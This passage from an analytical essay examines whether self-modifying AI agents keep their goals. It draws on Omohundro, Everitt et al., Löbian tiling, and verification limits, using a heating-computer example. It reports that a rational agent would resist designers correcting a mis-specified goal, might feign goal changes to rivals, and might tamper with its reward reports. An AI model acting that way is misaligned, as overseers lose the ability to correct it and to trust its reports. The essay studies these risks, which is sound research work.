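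Colthurst (2013) raised two objections. One is that the agent usually wouldn't have to construct the map, because the evidence for a new theory tends to suggest how it relates to the old one. Special relativity, for instance, limited the range of possible velocities and specified how to combine them. The more serious objection is that although U(φ(x)) is a well-formed goal, it probably isn't what the agent wants. For example, suppose the heating computer's old model gives each room a single temperature, and its new one gives a temperature at every point. If φ takes the average, a room that is 10 degrees on one side and 34 on the other counts as a perfect 22.

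People disagree about whether a successful translation leaves the goal unchanged. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* supports the view that it does, by analogy with science, where a new theory has to account for the old observations. Astronomers who put the Sun at the centre, for example, still had to explain why it appears to rise and set. Similarly, learning what warmth is made of shouldn't by default change whether one values it. On this view, the agent always wanted warm rooms and learns from physics what they are.

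*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay, argues that goals do change in such cases. If an agent expresses its goals in an ontology, and greater intelligence changes that ontology, then its goals can't stay independent of its intelligence. A paperclip maximizer would have to keep "paperclip" meaningful each time it revised its understanding of physics, which is work that agents with other goals might avoid. Jessica Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* likewise holds that translated values differ from the originals and that extrapolating values leaves some parameters free. The 2026 essay also predicts that goals will shift towards valuing intelligence for its own sake, but this prediction depends on competition between agents, which a single sealed machine doesn't face. The essay lists evidence that would count against its argument, such as increasingly capable models that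 keep their literal training targets through major changes in how they represent the world.

Both views seem right about some cases. If every room has an even temperature, the old goal ranks the new states unambiguously, and calling the translation a change of goal seems wrong. If a room has a cold side and a hot side, the old goal doesn't determine a ranking. The machine could use the average temperature, the temperature at the bed or the temperature at the coldest point, and all three agree with the old goal wherever it applied. Information limits can't settle the matter, because each option takes only a few bits to describe. Value drift means a change that the earlier goals didn't call for, and here they call for some translation but don't determine which one.

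A goal can reduce this freedom by including rules for its own revision, but the agent still has to find a translation that satisfies them. De Blanc's experimental search started from random values and got stuck at several different solutions, and he kept the best of ten runs. An agent that stopped after one run might have ended up with a different goal, despite starting with the same goal and the same two models.

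## When an agent would choose to keep its goal

The information limits allow a sealed machine to reverse its goal, replace it with a simpler one, or copy a new one from an old log file. A machine that rewrote itself at random could make any of these changes, but one that predicts the results of each rewrite and ranks them by its current goal usually has a reason to keep that goal.

### Omohundro's argument

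Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. A system's goal shapes everything it does afterwards, so few rewrites matter more. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of Omohundro's talk on the paper, gives the example of an agent that loves books and acquires the goal of burning them. An agent that foresaw itself working against its current goal in this way would rank the change very low. It would also rank milder changes low. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro describes a chess robot that resists having checkers added to its goal because it would then play less chess.

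The goal doesn't have to be sensible for an agent to keep it. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of an AI that prefers to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. When the AI reflects on this preference, it finds that having it leads to more such cheesecakes, which is what it prefers.

Omohundro uses "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless something counteracts it. The talk lists three exceptions to the drive to keep a goal. First, a goal might refer to its own storage, such as "maximize the time for which my stored utility function has the value zero", and the system could best satisfy this goal by overwriting the stored function. Second, a system whose goal takes up a lot of memory might delete the parts it expects never to use. Third, a system in conflict with others might gain from visibly changing its goal.

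Omohundro also expects self-improving systems to write out their goals explicitly, because later versions will also rewrite themselves and will need a record of what to preserve. Doing so could change the goals somewhat, because writing down a single ranking means settling any conflicts they had left open.

### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned the argument into theorems in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). At each step, their agent chooses both an action in the world and the utility function or policy it will use next. A utility function gives each history of actions and observations a score between 0 and 1. The agent discounts each later step by a further factor of γ, which is below 1, so the total score is at most 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99.

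They compare three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function, but predicts its actions as if its present policy would choose them all, whatever it has done to itself.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts that its modified self will choose the actions.

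For the realistic agent, the value of an action a after history h is

Q(h, a) = E[u_t(h′) + γ V(h′; π_(t+1))],

where h′ is the history one step later, π_(t+1) is the policy that the agent has just installed, and V is the value of everything that follows, still scored by u_t. The ignorant agent has its present policy in place of π_(t+1), and the hedonistic agent has u_(t+1) in place of u_t.

Suppose the computer that heats 1,000 rooms makes one decision a day with γ = 0.99, and scores each day by the share of rooms that match its list. Its boiler is weak, so it can get only 900 rooms right. It considers switching to a goal that gives every outcome a score of 1. Every temperature would then score the same, so suppose the successor would leave every room at 18 degrees, which matches the list in about 500 rooms.

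| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 90 | 100 | switch |
| Ignorant | 90 | 90 | either |
| Realistic | 90 | 50 | keep |

Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of these results. For a hedonistic agent, no policy is better than always installing a utility function that gives every outcome a score of 1. An ignorant agent is indifferent between modifications, so it might accidentally choose one that wrecks it.

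The proof for the realistic agent uses induction. Suppose the current policy is optimal by the original utility function u_1, and a candidate successor would do worse by u_1 after some observation the agent considers possible. Installing that successor has a strictly lower expected value than keeping the current policy, so the agent doesn't install it. Any policy it does install must therefore also be optimal by u_1, and the same argument applies at the next step.

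Everitt and colleagues concede that, almost by definition, a realistic agent performs well as measured by u_1, since its value function is expected u_1-utility. The theorem adds that the agent's successors do equally well, even if the agent breaks ties arbitrarily. Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, which is also true for ignorant agents.

The theorem guarantees only equally good actions in the situations that the agent actually reaches, so the utility function can still change. If the heating computer never opens the windows, it could scramble its rules for what to do after opening them, much as in Omohundro's exception for unused parts of a goal. An observer who read the goal from the computer's memory would then find that the goal had changed, although the rooms were as warm as before.

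The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which of its actions modify it, and does not cover tampering with observations. A chess program whose goal is to receive reward would keep that goal, but it might still alter the game software to report wins that never happened.

### Imperfect choices and imperfect knowledge

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept this model but dropped the assumption that the agent is perfectly rational. Their "ε-optimizer" starts with a policy whose expected discounted utility is within ε of the best possible. Let δ be the expected loss from step t onwards, compared with going back to the original policy at that point. Seen from step 1, discounting shrinks this loss to γ^(t−1)δ, and an ε-optimizer may accept any loss up to ε. So

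δ ≤ ε/γ^(t−1),

until δ reaches the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). If the heating computer has γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, which is one ten-thousandth of the maximum, this gives:

| Day | Largest expected loss from then on, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 230 | 0.1 |
| 459 | 1 |
| 688 | 10 |
| 918 | 100 |

Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come very close to this bound. In the heating example, the computer could install a series of successors that heat every room correctly up to day 917 and get every room wrong from then on. On day 1, the plan's discounted loss is just under 0.01, so an ε-optimizer may choose it. The plan requires no outside input, and specifying the day takes only about ten bits, so the information limits don't rule it out either.

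Heavier discounting speeds up the decline. With γ = 0.9 and the same relative error, the loss could be total after about three months. The loss as seen from day 1 never exceeds ε, so this wouldn't matter to designers who really cared that little about later days. But designers often discount only because planning far ahead is too hard to compute.

With imperfect knowledge, by contrast, the error doesn't grow over time. Suppose an agent optimizes perfectly, but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step. By the theorem for realistic agents, it never installs a successor that does worse by its own slightly wrong utility function. The error therefore persists, but the agent loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) from any step onwards. The same reasoning applies to wrong beliefs about the environment and a wrong discount factor.

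An error that doesn't grow can still be large from the start. For γ = 0.99, the loss from a utility function that is wrong by 0.01 is at most 2 out of 100. If the agent's predictions are off by one percentage point at each step, the bound on the loss is 99.5 out of 100, and Tětek and colleagues show that this bound is tight to within a factor of 2.

The exponential result is a worst case, and the comparison behind it slightly favors agents that can't modify themselves. Tětek and colleagues assume that such an agent stays within ε of the best choice at every step. But a fixed program could also contain an instruction to get every room wrong from day 918. The fixed agent does better because it is assumed to make every decision with the same fairly good procedure, whereas the self-modifying agent's procedure only has to be good on day 1.

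### Bribes, threats and inspections

Both analyses assume that the environment can react only to what the agent does, not to a modification itself. Without this assumption, a realistic agent can have good reasons to change its goal.

Orseau and Ring, who model self-modification much as Everitt and colleagues do, considered an agent that accepts a reward for making itself worse. Suppose an agent's goal is to collect reward, and it currently gets 0.6 per step. Someone offers it a reward of 1 at every step, forever, if it replaces itself with a program that always prints the same symbol. With γ = 0.99, accepting is worth 100 and refusing is worth 60, so a realistic agent accepts. Its present goal is then fully satisfied, although nothing remains that could pursue it. The heating computer's goal concerns the rooms, so it would accept such an offer only if doing so led to better temperatures.

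Omohundro gives examples of systems that might change their goals because keeping them would be worse. A system that has run out of money might accept payment to promote a marketer's products. A defeated military system might agree to a modification that preserves some of its goals if it would otherwise be destroyed.

An agent may have reason to change its goal if the change makes a commitment credible. The AGI-08 talk credits Carl Shulman with observing that an agent could change its utility function so that it values retaliating even at a loss to itself, and then reveal this to its rivals. Rivals have little reason to believe an agent's threats if retaliating would only leave it worse off. Once it values retaliation, they have reason to believe them, and it may never have to retaliate. An agent can also protect itself from blackmail by adopting a goal under which giving in is the worst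 possible outcome. Haggstrom (2020) announced a paper with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy, *An AGI modifying its utility function in violation of the strong orthogonality thesis*, that re-examines Omohundro's theory for an AI that has to deal with other agents.

If rivals can't inspect the agent's code, the agent could keep its old goal and pretend to have changed, which would work just as well. If they can inspect it, only a real change will convince them. That change may outlast its purpose, because even if the agent later becomes too powerful to threaten, it will judge any proposal to change back by its new goal.

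In all these cases the agent still judges the change by its present goal, as Omohundro's argument requires, but finds that changing serves that goal better. Omohundro calls such situations rare and artificial. That seems right for a machine that nobody inspects, but less so when many AI systems can read each other's code. A sealed machine would have this kind of reason to change its goal only if it could predict from its starting state that someone would examine its memory.

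### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals, even when nobody bribes or threatens it. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing ends for good reasons). Omohundro's argument is supposed to apply to agents with almost any goal, so it can rely only on means-rationality. But an agent that abandons a goal stops taking the means to it only once it no longer has that goal. Southan and colleagues conclude that the agent never fails to take a required means to a goal it has.

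In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, one critic used a simplified example from the paper. Marian has the goal of painting a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. She paints on the first day without pressing the button, and she no longer has the goal on the second, so on the paper's account she is never irrational. The critic argued that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still has the goal then and keeping it is a necessary means to a blue wall.

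The paper already addresses this objection by arguing that an agent may set itself up to fail at a goal it will no longer have when it fails, because it never fails at a goal it still has. The critic responds that means-rationality concerns whether the agent takes the necessary means, not whether it eventually fails, and Marian can see on the first day that she isn't taking them.

Other critics suspected that the argument applies only to agents that don't plan ahead, or that judge the future by whatever goal they will have then. The second kind is close to the hedonistic agent of Everitt and colleagues, and would have an incentive to adopt a goal that is very easy to satisfy. Southan answered that the argument doesn't depend on either assumption. Southan claims only that abandoning a goal isn't instrumentally irrational, not that AI systems will abandon their goals, and agrees that keeping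 a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it.

The critics seem right about any agent whose goal ranks whole futures. When deciding whether to keep its goal, such an agent compares a future with a blue wall to one without and chooses by its present ranking, whether or not anyone will still want the wall blue on the second day. But it is possible to build a system whose goal guides only its current action, and calling that system irrational wouldn't help predict what it does. Omohundro's conclusion therefore depends on how a system evaluates the future, which the theorem for realistic agents states as an explicit assumption.

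### Goals that limit their own rate of change

Keeping a goal forever isn't always desirable, especially if its designers may have made mistakes. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) proposes giving a system a higher-level goal, or metagoal, that controls how quickly its ordinary goals change. Goertzel doubts that designers could do this by making part of the code unchangeable, because an adaptable system would often find ways around the fixed part.

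Let G(t) be the system's goals at time t, and let d measure the distance between two sets of goals. A stability metagoal directs the system to make each change smaller than the last:

d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c · d(G(t), G(t−N)), with c < 1.

Suppose d counts the rooms whose listed temperature differs, the first change affects 10 rooms, and c is 0.9. The next change must affect fewer than 9 rooms and the one after that fewer than 8.1, so all the changes together affect fewer than 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 rooms.

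A looser metagoal only limits how much the goal can change per interval, requiring d(G(t+N), G(t)) ≤ k. If k is one room a day, the whole list could be different after 1,000 days. The limit would give the designers time to notice the change, but it wouldn't keep the goal close to the original.

Goertzel uses fixed-point theorems to argue that such a system will settle into a statistically steady pattern of behaviour, but only sketches the proofs. Random disturbances would keep the changes from shrinking to zero. Since both conditions compare each goal only with recent ones, small changes could still add up.

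The choice of d also matters greatly. If d is the number of bits needed to turn the old goal into the new one, even a strict limit would let the system reverse every preference at once. If d counts rooms, the same reversal has the largest possible distance, 1,000. Goertzel lists seven ways the argument could fail, including an inappropriate distance measure and the possibility that later self-modifications might gradually work around the metagoal. More elaborate versions let the metagoal and the distance measure evolve slowly too.

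Omohundro's argument implies that an agent judging changes only by its ordinary goals has no reason to let them change, even slowly. To accept such changes, the agent must also value the metagoal enough to outweigh the expected harm to its present goals.

### Preserving a goal does not improve it

The limit on goal information applies however carefully a sealed machine chooses its rewrites, because its method of choosing also comes from its starting state. A motive to preserve its goal can lead the machine to reject many rewrites that the limit allows, including those that would erase the goal, and gives it a reason to keep error-corrected copies. But the machine would be preserving U_0, the goal it started with, which may differ from the reference goal U*.

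Suppose the heating computer's list matches the tenants' wishes in 900 of the 1,000 rooms. If it preserves the list perfectly, it also preserves all 100 errors. Correcting an error would make things worse by its present goal. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct a badly specified utility function. If the designers intended the agent's utility function to change as it learned what people want, the agent would prefer to become one that doesn't learn.

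The same motive can keep a machine from using information it already has. The machine whose goal is 22 degrees everywhere has every door card in its log file. Judged by U*, the best rewrite would make the cards its goal. A realistic agent would reject that rewrite because it would leave about 500 rooms at 18 degrees instead of 22.

A motive to change the goal doesn't supply missing information either. Suppose the machine has no record of the cards, but predicts that the tenants will open the case in a year and scrap any computer whose list doesn't match their wishes. It would have a strong reason to adopt U* as its goal, but any list it wrote would be a guess and would probably match the wishes in only about 500 rooms.

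## What the limits say about trusting a successor

An agent that wants to keep its goal has to work out which rewrites would keep it. The theorem about realistic agents assumes this ability, because these agents can predict how each possible successor would act. But the most useful successors are the hardest to predict. If the computer that heats the building knew every decision a cleverer successor would make, it could make those decisions itself. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) looked for agents that approve successors of nearly the same design, including similar goals, so that the pattern can repeat like tiles on a floor. Such an agent has to trust its successor based on general properties, without knowing its particular actions. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a later paper on this problem by Benja Fallenstein and Nate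 Soares, the first agent's reasoning about later versions has to be reliable because self-improving agents may far surpass human intelligence.

### An agent that acts only on proof

Suppose the heating computer has a single safety goal, that no room ever gets hotter than 24 degrees. It reasons in a theory T, a set of axioms and rules of inference that includes ordinary arithmetic, and it takes an action only if it has found a proof in T that the action is safe. Now it considers installing a successor with the same goal, theory and rule, but a faster search for proofs. Installing a successor is itself an action, so the computer needs a proof in T that doing so is safe. The obvious argument goes like this:

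1. The successor takes an action b only if T proves that b is safe.
2. So for every action b that the successor takes, "b is safe" is a theorem of T.
3. So every action that the successor takes is safe.

The computer can prove the first two statements from the successor's code. To prove the third, it needs a proof in T that whatever T proves about safety is true. Löb's theorem rules this out, because a consistent theory T that includes arithmetic can prove "if T proves A, then A" only when it can already prove A.

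The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves A, then A", and add "A is false" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged theory proves that T doesn't prove A. But the enlarged theory is inconsistent only if T proves A, so it has in effect proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it must therefore be inconsistent, so T proves A.

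So the computer can approve the successor only if it first proves that every action the successor might take is safe, which is the work the successor was meant to take over. The designers can't fix this by giving T an axiom that T is sound, because by Löb's theorem T would then prove every statement, including that dangerous boiler settings are safe.

The obstacle also arises outside arithmetic and for reasoners with limited memory and speed. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gives a version of Löb's theorem for such reasoners. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, widely used in game theory and computer science, become inconsistent once agents can reason about self-referential sentences. It proposes two weaker logics that avoid this.

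### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest remedy is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let T_0 be arithmetic, and let each T_(k+1) be T_k plus axioms stating that T_k is sound. A computer that reasons in T_5 can trust a successor that reasons in T_4, which can trust one that reasons in T_3. The computer at T_0 can't approve any successor that acts on proof, so the line ends after five rewrites. Each generation can also prove less than its parent.

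Herreshoff found an infinite series of theories in which each one proves the next sound, so successors can keep moving to the next theory without running out. But an agent that uses this construction, known as Marcello's waterfall, may put off achieving its goal forever, according to *Vingean Reflection*, a discussion of open problems in this area. Suppose the goal is to flush a boiler at some point. On Monday, the agent can prove that its Tuesday self will do only what leads to a flushed boiler, so waiting a day is provably fine. The same argument works every day after that, and the agent never flushes the boiler. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox.

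Two other constructions avoid both problems. In the consistency waterfall, each theory proves only that the next is consistent. In parametric polymorphism, every generation uses the same theory, which contains a symbol κ for some unspecified whole number. The theory can prove that its own theorems hold with κ − 1 in place of κ, provided κ is above zero. Since κ is finite, the agent can't prove that a task will get done if each generation leaves it to the next forever. *Vingean Reflection* doesn't present either construction as final. One remaining problem is how an agent can trust other reasoners in its environment.

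Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, considers a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems in the machine's own theory, T. When the assistant reports that it has proved an action b safe, the machine can't act on the report until it has checked the proof line by line, even though it already knows how the check will end. Programming the machine to accept "T proves that b is safe" in place of "b is safe" would solve the problem for this assistant.

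If a successor will make an unlimited number of decisions, an agent may know that, for every n, it can prove the nth decision safe, and still be unable to prove that all the decisions are safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether some theory could always make this step from each case to all cases, and Weaver proved that no consistent theory that includes arithmetic can. Consider the statement "n does not encode a proof that 0 = 1". The theory can prove that, for every n, it can prove this statement. If n doesn't encode such a proof, a finite check will show it, and if n does, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything. A theory that could always make the step would therefore prove that no n encodes a proof that 0 = 1, and so prove its own consistency.

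To remedy this, Weaver adds a predicate, "assertible", for statements with a perfect rational justification. The enlarged theory lets one infer "A is assertible" from A, but not A from "A is assertible". It can also prove that all its own theorems are assertible. Weaver shows that if the original theory is sound, the enlarged one never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. An agent could then act on proofs that an action is assertibly safe. The step from "assertible" to "true" would be part of the agent's rule for acting rather than the theory, so the designers would have to vouch for it.

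### Trust based on probabilities

An agent that maximizes expected utility doesn't need a proof that its successor is safe. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning. They then prove tiling theorems for agents that follow updateless decision theory. Such an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face.

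In one version of this theory, a single calculation determines the agent's whole policy. If the environment reacts only to the agent's outward behaviour, every self-modifying policy has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because everything is settled in advance, so there are no later decisions for which the agent would have to trust its future self.

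Their main theorem concerns a version that chooses one action at a time. Suppose the heating computer could rewrite itself so that it must open the vents on the first cold day. The proof compares this with only pretending to do the rewrite:

- The rewrite is worth the same as pretending, in the case where the later self opens the vents anyway.
- That combination is worth no more than the best possible combination of a choice now and a choice on the cold day.
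- The computer expects its later self to choose at least as well as that best combination requires, so it loses nothing by leaving the choice open.

The last step depends on a strong assumption, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They also restrict each self-modification to a single later decision. Even then, the theorem shows only that no modification looks strictly better, so the agent might still make a change it is indifferent to.

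*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* allows the agent to misjudge the value of its later choices by up to ε. A self-modification can then seem better than leaving things alone by at most ε, because the later steps of the proof don't magnify the error. If the agent learns from experience, the error averages out to zero over time, given some further assumptions about how its choices in different situations are related. But the agent can still make occasional mistakes, and a single bad change to its goal may be permanent. Demski and colleagues point out that an agent can't learn how good a permanent change is, because it never sees all the consequences in a finite time. Learning also requires the agent to see the rewards of its choices, and an agent without outside input can't see rewards that come from outside.

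*seeking collaborators*, an invitation to join this research, attributes a loss of interest in the Löb's theorem approach to the hope that probabilistic results will be strong enough. It also describes tiling results so far as very theoretical. One commenter suggested avoiding the problem by keeping part of the learning algorithm fixed. The reply was that an algorithm nobody understands might contain inner agents with their own opinions about self-improvement.

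### Proof strength is not measured in bits

A sealed machine gains very little information by rewriting itself, and an agent that acts on proof can't approve a successor as strong as itself. A short derivation from standard results shows that the second limit doesn't follow from the first, and that having more information in its axioms doesn't by itself let an agent trust a stronger successor.

Start with arithmetic as T_0, and let T_(k+1) be T_k plus the single axiom "T_k is consistent". Each theory is strictly stronger than the one before, because by Gödel's theorem T_k can't prove the new axiom. To list the axioms of T_n, a program needs the axioms of arithmetic, a recipe for writing down the next consistency statement, and the number n. So

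K(T_n) ≤ K(n) + c,

which is roughly log n bits, as it was for n rewrites. A billion layers therefore add at most about 40 bits.

A consistency axiom gives the heating computer all the trust it needs for its safety goal. Suppose T_k proves that a certain program never lets any room go above 24 degrees in an exact model of the building, but a room does go above 24 degrees at step m. Simulating m steps would reveal the violation. T_k can carry out any finite simulation, so it would also prove that a room goes above 24 degrees, which would make it inconsistent. T_(k+1) has an axiom that T_k is consistent, so it can conclude that T_k's safety proof is correct.

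A computer could therefore start high in this series of theories and drop one level at each rewrite. At a billion rewrites a second, enough levels for the age of the universe would take about 101 bits at the start, so neither running out of levels nor storing the axioms is a practical problem. The real drawback is that the computer can approve only successors with weaker theories than its own.

Adding information doesn't remove this drawback. An axiom that merely records the results of a billion coin tosses makes a theory about a billion bits more complex, but doesn't help it prove that any other theory is consistent. Löb's theorem applies with or without that axiom. The machine also doesn't need outside input to strengthen its theory, since it can write down "T_n is consistent" for itself. But under its own rule, it can adopt this new axiom only with a proof that doing so is safe, and there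 is no such proof in T_n.

### Chaitin's theorem

A limit in bits does apply to proofs that a string is complex. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that for every consistent theory that includes arithmetic and has axioms a program can list, there is a number L such that the theory can't prove of any string x that its complexity, K(x), is greater than L. Yet all but finitely many strings have a complexity above L.

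The proof resembles the one that no program can compute K. Suppose a 5,100-bit program lists the theorems of T, stops at the first one of the form "K(x) > 6,000" and prints x. If it found such a theorem, x would have a complexity of at most 5,100 bits. This could be proved in T by following the program's run, and would contradict the theorem. So if T is consistent, it contains no such theorem. In general, L exceeds the complexity of the theory by at most a modest constant. A billion consistency axioms therefore raise L by only about 40 bits, however much they strengthen the theory in other ways.

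Suppose the computer controls a city with a million rooms, and its goal is a list of a million bits. After a rewrite, it checks whether the list has collapsed into something simple. If it finds a short program that outputs the new list, it can prove that the list has low complexity. But it can't prove that the complexity is above 6,000 bits, even if the true figure is a million. So no agent can confirm that it has preserved a complex goal by proving that its successor's goal is still complex.

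The agent can still prove that the complexity has barely changed, even if it can't tell what the complexity is. If the agent has a short program that turns the old list into the new one, and another that reverses the change, the two complexities differ by at most a small constant. But the same proof works when the rewrite replaces every setting with its opposite, so it doesn't show that the successor wants the same thing.

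One informal proposal tries to extend Chaitin's theorem to trust between agents. On this reading, the theorem means that 10 kilograms of axioms can't prove a 20-kilogram theorem. An agent whose program weighs 10 kilograms would gather 10 kilograms of observations. With 20 kilograms in total, it could prove that a new 12-kilogram agent is trustworthy, hand over its data and shut down. The new agent would have a stronger mathematical theory, learn faster and be able to repeat the process.

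One critic objected that an agent able to prove all this about the 12-kilogram agent must already be the more powerful of the two. The proposal's defender replied that the new agent learns more from the same data, which is a fair answer if the upgrade is meant to speed up learning. Another objection is harder to answer. Weight here is naturally measured in bits of Chaitin's omega, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts, because omega's first n bits determine which programs of up to n bits halt. An agent can keep raising its lower bound on omega by running programs and seeing which ones halt. But no computable process gives it matching upper bounds, so ordinary observations wouldn't supply more bits. The defender suggested that an agent could come to believe stronger axioms by induction as evidence for them built up, but conceded that formalizing this was the hard part.

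Comparing theories and theorems by weight also misrepresents the mathematics. Arithmetic proves "x = x" for every string x, including strings of a billion random bits, so a theory with little information can prove many theorems that contain far more. Chaitin's limit covers only statements that a particular string is complex. A theory that can't prove its own consistency lacks an axiom that would add very few bits to it. The proposal also can't work for a sealed machine, because such a machine can't gather observations.

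### The same text with a different interpreter

If measuring the goal doesn't work, the computer could compare the old goal with the new one. This is easy when the goals are stored as text. A program can compare two 1,000-bit lists in a tiny fraction of a second, and the error correction that protects the list relies on such comparisons.

Suppose the 1,000-room list takes up 125 bytes of eight bits each. The old code reads each byte from left to right. A rewrite installs faster code that happens to read each byte from right to left:

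| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First byte in memory | 11010000 | 11010000 |
| Settings for rooms 1 to 8 | 22, 22, 18, 22, 18, 18, 18, 18 | 18, 18, 18, 18, 22, 18, 22, 22 |
| Stored bits that match the original list | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rooms as the tenants want | 1,000 | about 500 |

Room 1 now gets the temperature meant for room 8, room 2 gets the one meant for room 7, and no room keeps its own setting. The stored text still passes every comparison, and the change is also within the information limits.

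Self-modification does not inherently protect the code that reads the goal. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that, for a certain class of self-modifying programs, every part of the program changes along some path of rewrites, and some path leads to any other program. In the proof, the program counts through the possibilities until it reaches the target, so the result is compatible with the enormous waiting times that the information limits imply.

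In this example the designers could easily find the fault by running both versions of the code on every room and comparing the results, because there are only 1,000 rooms and each version finishes quickly. But a successor could be built to run one more step of any chosen program P each day. The successor follows the list as long as P hasn't halted. If P ever halts, the successor reverses every setting from then on. It therefore pursues the original goal forever if and only if P never halts. No test can tell, for every possible successor, whether it will always act as the original would, because such a test could solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

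Rice's theorem, proved by Henry Rice in 1953, generalizes this. If some programs have a property and others don't, and the property depends only on what a program computes, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) contrasts such properties with decidable facts about a program's description, such as whether it has at most 100 states. Whether two goal texts are identical is also decidable. A real computer has finite memory, so in principle one could decide how it will behave by checking every state it can reach, but an 8-gigabyte memory has far too many states to check.

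Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have an automatic guarantee that it will stay safe. That conclusion is stronger than Rice's theorem supports. The theorem rules out an algorithm that judges every possible successor correctly, but it doesn't stop an agent from choosing a successor whose good behaviour it can prove.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that no gate, meaning a program that always halts and either accepts or rejects a proposed update, can accept all real improvements and nothing else. For any gate, one can write an update that runs the gate on its own code, then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help, and hiding the gate's code only makes such an update harder to find.

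A gate can still avoid accepting bad updates if it requires a proof for each update, as a Gödel machine does, and its proof system is sound. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate must miss infinitely many real improvements. It must also miss some successors that keep their goal. In the example with program P, a proof that the successor keeps its goal is a proof that P never halts, and every sound theory fails to prove this for infinitely many programs that never halt. If the successor will use the same kind of gate, the agent also has to trust that gate's proof system, and so faces the Löbian obstacle again.

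Comparing the complete program, including the code that reads the goal, also never accepts a successor whose behavior has changed, because identical programs on the same hardware behave identically. But it rejects every rewrite, even one that preserves the goal.

In practice, gates test updates for a limited time. Moser and colleagues prove that a gate can then find an improvement whenever a finite list of proposals contains one, if "improvement" means a better score on the time-limited test. Repeated updates can still do damage. Suppose the test counts how many of the 1,000 rooms' settings a program works out correctly within one second. The first version gets all of them right but always takes longer than a second, so it scores 0. Each update makes the program fast for one more room and wrong for another. After 500 updates, the score has risen from 0 to 500, while the number of settings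 the program would eventually get right has fallen from 1,000 to 500. The gate approved every update, and none was designed to deceive it. Moser and colleagues recommend an occasional test with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss.

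## Evidence from models trained on their own output

The closest real examples of self-modification are language models that train on text they generated, so that each model helps shape its successor. The information limits apply to these models if they train without outside input. The limits allow a model's values to stay the same, fade or change completely, so only experiments can show which usually happens.

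### The self-evolution trilemma

The most direct attempt to apply information theory to this question is the self-evolution trilemma, a February 2026 argument that a society of AI agents can't combine continuous self-evolution, complete isolation and constant safety.

The analysis represents human values as a probability distribution π* over possible outputs. After t rounds, the model has parameters Θ_t and produces outputs with distribution P_t. Its distance from human values is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(π*‖P_t), which is the average of log(π*(z)/P_t(z)) over outputs z drawn from π*. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical, and large if the model rarely produces outputs that are common under π*.

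In each round the model generates N outputs and trains on them. Isolation means that, after the start, human values can affect the next model only through the present one. This gives the chain

π* → Θ_0 → Θ_1 → Θ_2 → …

and, by the data processing inequality,

I(π*; Θ_(t+1)) ≤ I(π*; Θ_t).

So an isolated society can't end up with more information about human values than it had at the start. It could still keep all of that information, because the inequality also holds when the two sides are equal. A reversible update, for instance, can change every parameter without losing any information. The inequality therefore doesn't establish that the information inevitably decays, as the trilemma's proponents conclude.

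Another problem is that the inequality is informative only if people might have had different values, with a probability for each possibility, but π* is fixed in the rest of the argument. Specifying those probabilities or using algorithmic information instead would give a meaningful limit on gains, but it would not imply that a decline must occur.

### The sampling argument

The predicted decline actually comes from a separate argument about sampling:

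1. If a kind of safe behaviour A has probability P_t(A), the chance that none of the N samples shows it is (1 − P_t(A))^N. When P_t(A) is 1/N, this is about 37%.
2. If no sample shows A, nothing in the training data directly maintains it.
3. By assumption, if the samples also contain nothing similar to A, the expected probability of A falls by at least a fixed fraction, apart from a small error term.
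4. Over many rounds, rare kinds of safe behaviour therefore tend to disappear, and D(π*‖P_t) rises.

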